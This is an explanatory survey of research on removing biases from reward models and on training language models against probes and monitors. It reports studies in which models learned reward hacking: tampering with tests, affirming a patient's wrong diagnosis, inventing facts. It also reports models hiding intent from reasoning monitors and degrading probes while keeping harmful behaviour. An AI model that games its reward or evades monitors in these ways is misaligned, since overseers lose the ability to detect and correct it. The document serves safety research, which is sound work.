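### Which biases a projection can remove

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested projections on five reward models. They computed each direction as the difference in means between texts that differed in one property, such as short and wordy versions of the same correct solution. They then removed the direction from the final representation, which for a linear reward head gives the same scores as removing it from w.

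The test for length bias measured how often each model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions were about as long as the short correct ones.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
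| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, had appeared to identify wordy correct solutions only because it scored long answers higher. After the edit it did no better than chance. The four newer models were biased against long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length. The edit removed most of this bias in three of them but reduced it only slightly in the fourth.

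The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the edit almost eliminated this drop. But the edit also weakened an appropriate preference for direct answers. On mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, it scored the direct correct answer above the hesitant one every time before the edit, but only 59.9% of the time afterward.

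The edit had mixed effects on position bias. The researchers moved the correct answer among four positions and measured accuracy on mathematics at each. The edit cut the standard deviation across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa, but left it at about 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together had little effect on general accuracy, lowering the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count a loss of less than 5 points as acceptable, which is lenient, but no model lost more than about 2 points.

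Projecting out a single direction for agreement did not fix sycophancy. When the researchers added a wrong suggested answer to questions the reward models had gotten right, the models switched to it 24 to 63% of the time. The projection often reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to follow users who were right. On one set of questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B adopted wrong suggestions 55.4% of the time before the projection and 52.4% after. When the model had been wrong and the user suggested the correct answer, it followed the user 78.0% of the time before the projection and 19.6% after.

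This makes sense if the value of agreement depends on whether the user is right. As with compliance and harmful requests, the score needs a coordinate that combines agreement with whether the user is right. Removing agreement treats right and wrong users alike. Fein and colleagues found another bias that they expect to be hard to remove by projection. Rewards correlated weakly, usually around 0.1 but up to 0.4, with how typical a text was of a particular language model's style. Style is closely tied to content, so one direction is unlikely to isolate it.

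### Removing several directions at once

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) built edits from each reward model's mistakes. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs of a good response and one with a planted flaw, such as an invented legal authority, a missing step of reasoning or a deleted caveat. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good responses, and an AI model inserted the flaws while keeping the length nearly constant. Eight reward models preferred the good response in 68 to 84% of pairs, but one of them did so in only 21% of the pairs with a deleted caveat.

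For each reward model, the researchers picked the three or four kinds of flaw it handled worst. For each kind, they averaged the flawed representation minus the good one over the training pairs the model got wrong. The resulting directions span a subspace, and the researchers subtracted α times the projection of w onto that subspace from w.

An α of 1 removes the directions, but the researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, which reverse the sign of the weights along them, so the edited score penalises whatever those directions represent. Applying α = 2.5 to length in the three-coordinate example would lower the weight on length from 0.5 to −0.75, and B would outscore A by 1 to 0.5.

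On new pairs with the targeted flaws, the share of correct choices rose from 62% to 86%, averaged over the eight models. The paper's text gives the average gain as 21.1 points, which is smaller than its table of results implies. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with general preference data, reached only 70%, though there were fewer than 160 of those pairs. On the other kinds of flaw, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points. Accuracy also rose for seven of the eight models on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, but the researchers had taken that benchmark into account when choosing α.

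HARVE raised accuracy on the sycophantic flaws from about 77% to 90%, which seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' result. The benchmarks explain much of the difference. In HARVE's pairs, the response that tries too hard to please the user is always the worse one, so a score that penalised all agreement could do well. Fein and colleagues also tested cases where the user was right, which is where the drawback appeared.

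Even a careful benchmark can miss a bad edit to a reward score. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proves that an edit that works, one that overcorrects and one that shifts the reward to another bias can give identical results on every measure taken on a fixed set of test outputs, even if the tester knows the true quality of every output. The difference appears only when someone uses the edited score to choose outputs or train a model, because the outputs it scores highest may be unlike those in the test.

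Testing the outputs that the edited score selects is therefore more informative. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 candidate solutions per mathematics problem. Removing the length direction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The selected solutions were correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% before the edit.

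## Training a model on the score

Training on the probe's score changes the model's weights, unlike selecting outputs by score. Those weights determine both the outputs and the activations the probe scores, so the score can rise because the outputs improve or because the model represents the same outputs differently.

### Three design choices

Suppose a model writes output A half the time and output B the other half. A scores 3 and B scores 1, so the average score is 2. Training could raise the average to 2.5 by making the model write A 75% of the time. It could also shift the model's representations of both outputs so that A scores 3.5 and B scores 1.5. The average would again be 2.5, but the model would still write B half the time.

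These changes correspond to two terms in the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average score fastest. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes output y, let s(y) be the score of y, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Then

∇(average score) = average of [s(y) × ∇log π(y)] + average of [∇s(y)]

The term with π makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The term with ∇s raises the scores of outputs the model already writes.

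A developer chooses between these terms by deciding how the score enters training. Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward for a finished output and follows only the term with π. Putting the score into the loss and differentiating it through the activations follows the term with ∇s. This term specifies exactly how to change each activation, but the changes need not improve the text.

The developer also decides which model the probe reads. If the probe reads a frozen copy, the score of a given text can't change, so ∇s is zero and training can raise the average score only by changing what the model writes. This requires running a second model. Reading the model being trained avoids this and may give a more current signal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that the deep-layer activations of the model in training correlate closely with human preferences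 and can improve a reward model. That correlation might not hold if the model is trained on those activations.

The last choice is whether to keep the probe fixed or refit it during training. A fixed probe may become out of date as the model's representations drift. Refitting keeps the score tied to the labels, but training then pushes against each new direction that separates the labels, and might eventually leave no such direction for a linear probe to find.

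Five studies combine these choices differently. In the Stanford course project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) rewarded a small model for arithmetic that a probe scored as correct. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes to make a model less toxic. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, rewarded a model for correcting its own false claims. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, compared fixed and refitted probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised a model when a monitor flagged it for suspected cheating.

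| Study | Role of the score | Model the probe reads | Probe during training | Strictly linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Reward | Recent copy of the trained model | Fixed | Yes |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | Labels for preference pairs | Original model | Fixed | Yes |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Loss | Trained model | Fixed | Yes |
| Prasad and colleagues | Reward | Frozen original | Fixed | No |
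| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Loss | Trained model | Fixed or refitted | Some versions |
| Wong and colleagues | Penalty on the reward | Trained model | Fixed | No |

Two of the studies use attention probes, which are not linear, so no single direction w reproduces their scores. A linear probe averages the activations over tokens and takes one inner product, while an attention probe takes an inner product at every token and averages the results with weights that depend on a second inner product. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes its score as softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀAθ_v, where each row of A holds one token's activations. Doubling all the activations doubles the output of a linear probe without an intercept, but in an attention probe it also changes the token weights.

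None of the five fitted its probe to people's choices between outputs. Their labels marked toxicity, harm, dishonesty, cheating or factual and mathematical errors.

### A linear probe as the whole reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The reward came from a short program that checks answers. They then fitted a logistic regression probe to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning. The probe separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.98, and using it to pick one of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

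They then continued training with the probe's estimate of correctness as the only reward. The program still checked the answers, but its results no longer affected the model.

| Training step | Average probe score | Checked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

On new problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6%, and from 29.0% to 7.3% when the researchers started from an earlier version of the model. A developer who saw only the middle column would have thought that training was going well. The probe had learned features that were correlated with correct solutions in its training data but did not make them correct, and training the model on the score weakened that correlation.

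Milder uses of the probe did not cause this damage. In one, the reward was the program's grade multiplied by the probe's score, so a wrong answer could receive at most 0.1. In another, the probe selected four of every eight solutions for training, and the program graded those. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% with the first method and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% for training on the program's grade alone. Neither gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted one solution per problem.

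Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that results improve as the probe supplies less of the training signal. Their experiments don't isolate that effect, because every design that relied less on the probe also kept the exact check, and the check may have prevented the collapse. Human preferences have no exact check, so a developer who trains on a preference score can't copy these designs directly.

A probe can also help reinforcement learning without changing what it rewards. Training usually subtracts a baseline b, the expected reward for the prompt, from the reward of each output. This makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average, since

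average of [b × ∇log π(y)] = b × ∇(sum of all π(y)) = 0

because probabilities always sum to 1. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates b by linear regression on the trained model's activations and updates the regression at every step. A program that checks the answers still supplies the reward, so raising the probe's estimate earns the model nothing. The baseline must not depend on the output that receives the reward. If it did, b could not come out of the average, and the probe would bias the updates.

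### Using the score to label pairs

Using the score once, to label preference pairs, is a middle option between rewarding every output and never training on the score. Wehner and Fritz generated five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments with Gemma-3-1B, which had not yet had any alignment training. They scored the replies for toxicity with a linear probe on the model's activations, then trained the model with DPO, using the least toxic reply to each comment as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. For comparison, they also labelled pairs with RoBERTa, a classifier that reads only the text.

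| Labels from | Toxic replies after training | AUC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. The text classifier had an advantage because it also judged the final replies. With only 100 test prompts, the differences between 11%, 14% and 15% could easily be due to chance.

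More surprisingly, the last column shows that training on a probe's labels left toxicity easier to read from the activations than training on text alone did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's labels favored keeping the features that distinguished preferred from rejected replies. But they ran each condition once and call the results noisy, so the ordering may not replicate.

They also tried differentiating through a fixed probe while training the model to imitate toxic comments. Ordinary training raised the rate of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the probe's estimate of toxicity added to the loss as a penalty, the rate still rose to 35%. The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes still detected toxicity well, with AUCs of at least 0.957.

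### Rewarding the correction of false claims

The most developed use of probes as rewards comes from Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues worked on false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. Checking such claims normally requires a strong model with web search. They used one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label examples, and fitted four attention probes to imitate its judgments. The system then works as follows:

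1. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. When the second estimate is high, the model sees the claim in a separate context and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. In training, a probe on the frozen original model estimates whether the retraction or correction resolved the error. Retractions and corrections each have their own probe.
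4. The system multiplies this estimate by ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic, which the original model supplies as a judge. The product is the reward.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. That figure includes the monitoring probes and picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The researchers break it into three parts:

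| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections inserted during writing affect the rest of the answer | 35 |
| Corrections resolve errors, net of any they introduce | 13 |

The model's weights account for only 10 of the 58 points when it answers without help. The largest part comes from context, because the model writes the rest of an answer more carefully once it contains a correction. The original model, with monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, already achieved a reduction of around 31%. Training clearly improved the system, but the 58% figure describes the whole system, not the effect of the reward alone.

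At test time, the probes caught 56% of the false claims. The model fixed 22% of those and properly retracted another 36%, so it failed to fix or properly retract about two thirds of all the false claims it wrote.

Still, there is little sign that the model raised its probe scores without improving its answers. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. The reward probes selected corrections equally well when applied to the trained model instead of the frozen one, although that test used a single run. Gemini supplied the probes' labels and measured the final result, so any kind of error it misses would affect both. The researchers checked its labels by hand to reduce this risk.

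The main appeal of probes is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini as the grader, whereas the probes cost about $3,800. They say the frozen copy made it easier for the model to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe, but that this could change with more training.

### Fixed and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* differentiates the loss through the trained model's own activations, which seems to be the design most likely to fail. The probes provide the only alignment signal. To leave room for improvement, the researchers chose two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B that others had modified to remove its refusals. They also trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest.

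The linear version scores each token as z = w · h + b, where a positive z indicates harm. The loss for a token is

max(0, 1 + z)

so it reaches zero once z is −1 or lower. Another term keeps the model close to the original on ordinary requests. In one condition the probe stayed fixed. In the other, the researchers updated it after every change to the model, using the same labelled texts each time.

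With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on a standard test stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to satisfy the probe while its harmful behaviour persisted. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following remained close to the original's. The refitted probes also made Qwen more honest when a prompt pressured it to contradict its own beliefs:

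| Detector | Honesty |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| Several nonlinear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

The versions with several probes flag a token if any one probe does. This rule takes the largest of several scores, so it is not linear even when each probe is. For harmfulness, several nonlinear probes also did better than a single linear one, although both had separated harmful from harmless texts about equally well beforehand. A single direction may detect a fault but leave the model too many ways to avoid the penalty.

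The researchers compared their method with DPO on Mistral, using the same pairs of harmful and benign replies. Training with the probes gave a better combination of safety and ability when there were few pairs, and DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs. Probe training also made Mistral more resistant to both kinds of attack tested. On Llama, DPO gave the best resistance to one of the attacks, but the probes did much better on the other.

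Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' replies to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and a large share, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text.

This happens because the loss penalises harm but doesn't reward clarity or explaining why the model won't help. A preference score could do better if its training pairs included clear refusals alongside evasive or garbled replies, since people would presumably pick the refusals. The honesty training had no such side effect. Qwen's replies stayed coherent, and it challenged false premises instead of changing the subject.

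After training the models, the researchers fitted new linear probes to them. For harmfulness, these probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Linear probes could therefore still detect both properties after training. However, the probes were tested on held-out texts of the same kind as those used to fit them. Detecting harm in a new model's own outputs is harder, because those outputs may look quite different.

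### Why an accurate monitor can still fail

The two detectors that began with similar accuracy but trained models differently are an example of a wider problem. Wong and colleagues studied it in three settings where reinforcement learning led Qwen3-4B to cheat by tampering with the tests of a programming problem, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or padding a biography with invented facts. They ran each experiment ten times.

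In the programming setting, the researchers penalized the model whenever an attention probe or a language model judge flagged likely cheating. In most runs, the model learned to cheat anyway. The researchers then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, while a real monitor tends to make the same mistake on similar outputs.

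Randomness doesn't make accuracy irrelevant, as a calculation with their rewards shows. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned 3 more, so successful cheating earned 3.5. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. If the penalty is 3 points and the monitor has 90% accuracy, the expected rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

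With 70% accuracy, cheating would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, so cheating would earn more even though nobody can predict the monitor's errors. The two would earn the same at 82.5% accuracy. The success rate also matters, since honest attempts would earn as much as cheating under the 70% monitor if they succeeded 60% of the time. This fits the finding that, with no monitor, every run on the hardest problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest.

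Tests before training were a poor guide to which judge would work. Four language models had similar accuracy as judges on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Evasion learned against one judge also worked against others. In runs trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%, so keeping a judge out of training is not enough to keep it reliable.

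To measure drift, the researchers ran the same texts through the trained and original models and compared the probe's scores. When they used a fixed probe as a penalty, its scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were on average 0.24 lower in the trained model (95% interval 0.12 to 0.37), even though training did not differentiate through the probe. This drift appeared after the model had already learned to get cheating outputs past the probe, so checking only the final model would not show how the failure began.

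A probe fitted to examples of the actual cheating from three earlier runs largely stopped the cheating. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the new probe, the scores didn't drift. In runs that presented the problems in a different order, cheating stayed suppressed, but the scores drifted by 0.32. A developer who looked only at behaviour would not have noticed the probe losing accuracy.

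Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but drift also increased. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. When probes scored the outputs, discarding suspicious ones instead of penalising them caused no drift, though the model still learned to cheat in some runs. Discarding does not favour outputs with low scores over those just under the cut-off.

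To apply these lessons to the other two settings, the researchers lowered the cut-off, added easier problems, and either discarded outputs (with probes) or used a stronger judge. In the medical setting, both monitors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography setting, the judge cut the rate of cheating by 86 percentage points and the probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

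### The dispute over training on probes

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train a model only on its outputs, never on what interpretability tools reveal about how it produced them. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior. Training on the tools' readings teaches the model to defeat them, so developers lose the tools when they matter most. The rule also covers indirect uses, because if a developer repeatedly fixes only the problems that a monitor detects, the problems that remain will be the ones it misses.

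The essay's evidence came from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's written reasoning made the model hide its intent and did not stop most of the misbehaviour. Mowshowitz recounts that the penalty helped early in training but failed later, so a short experiment can make a risky method look safe. The result may not carry over to activations, because written reasoning is text that the model chooses token by token.

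In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study, a model trained on fixed probes learned to satisfy them and went on causing harm, which supports Mowshowitz. With refitted probes, behaviour improved and new probes still worked. This is evidence against a rule without exceptions, as is the hallucination result, within the amount of training it covers.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026), who also worked on the cheating experiments, defends studying the method without endorsing its use in leading models. Nanda argues that every training signal is a stand-in for what developers want, and that whether activations are a worse stand-in than behaviour is an empirical question. Some goals may be easier to specify with activations, such as that a model should not act well only because it knows someone is watching.

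Nanda expected regular refitting to be more dangerous than training against a fixed probe, because refitting puts pressure on whether any probe can read the property. After training against a fixed probe, a developer could probably fit another one. Later results from ETH Zurich and Tübingen go against the first prediction, since refitting made training work and both properties stayed readable. New probes could also still detect harmfulness after training against fixed ones, as Nanda expected. The experiments used fairly light training on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so Nanda's concern could still prove right with much more optimisation.

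A commenter on Nanda's post objects that developers need a detector they have kept out of training. If a model trained on its behaviour still misbehaves, developers can look for signs in its reasoning or activations. If they have trained on the activations and the signs disappear, they can't tell whether the model improved or the detector stopped working. Another commenter replies that activations support many different tools, and some can keep working when one fails. That is true, but the four judges declined together, which shows that keeping a tool out of training doesn't guarantee that it is independent. Developers would have to demonstrate its independence in each case.

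One precedent from the same discussion is that developers have trained for years on the scores of reward models, whose linear heads are probes, without any obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model reads its own activations, so it resembles the frozen-copy design, and this precedent is no evidence about probes that read the activations of the model being trained.

As the gradient at the start of this section shows, a reward gives a model no direct credit for representing the same text differently. It can only make some outputs more likely than others. Some researchers therefore defend rewards on the ground that they act on behaviour more than on representations. But the weights that determine the words also determine the activations, so changing the words usually changes the activations too. The drift that Wong and colleagues measured arose from reward penalties alone. A model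 that changes only its behaviour can also satisfy a probe without improving, as the arithmetic experiment showed.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts that Mowshowitz's argument applies to language models but describes a different architecture to which it might not apply. It has separate stores of beliefs and desires, and desire is a linear function of belief, the same form as a preference score. A probe reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward updates only the desires, so training cannot directly change what the probe reads. In a later footnote, Byrnes concedes that if the system finds by chance a deceptive plan that the probe doesn't detect, the reward will still reinforce it. A frozen copy gives ordinary language models part of this protection, but the reward will still reinforce deceptive plans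 that the probe doesn't detect.

The dispute has commercial stakes. Goodfire says it wants to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. Critics in the discussion of Nanda's post worry that leading developers would adopt such a method because it improved their models, before anyone had shown that detectors still work after it is used. These critics think the burden of proof should fall on those who want to use the method.

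Whichever side is right, developers can catch probe failures in training much more easily with a measure that doesn't depend on activations. In the arithmetic experiment, checking 200 answers each from steps 20 and 60 would have revealed the fall from 58% to 39%. For a preference score, developers can use blind comparisons between successive versions of the model. If the score keeps rising but people stop preferring the newer outputs, the developer should stop training on the score.
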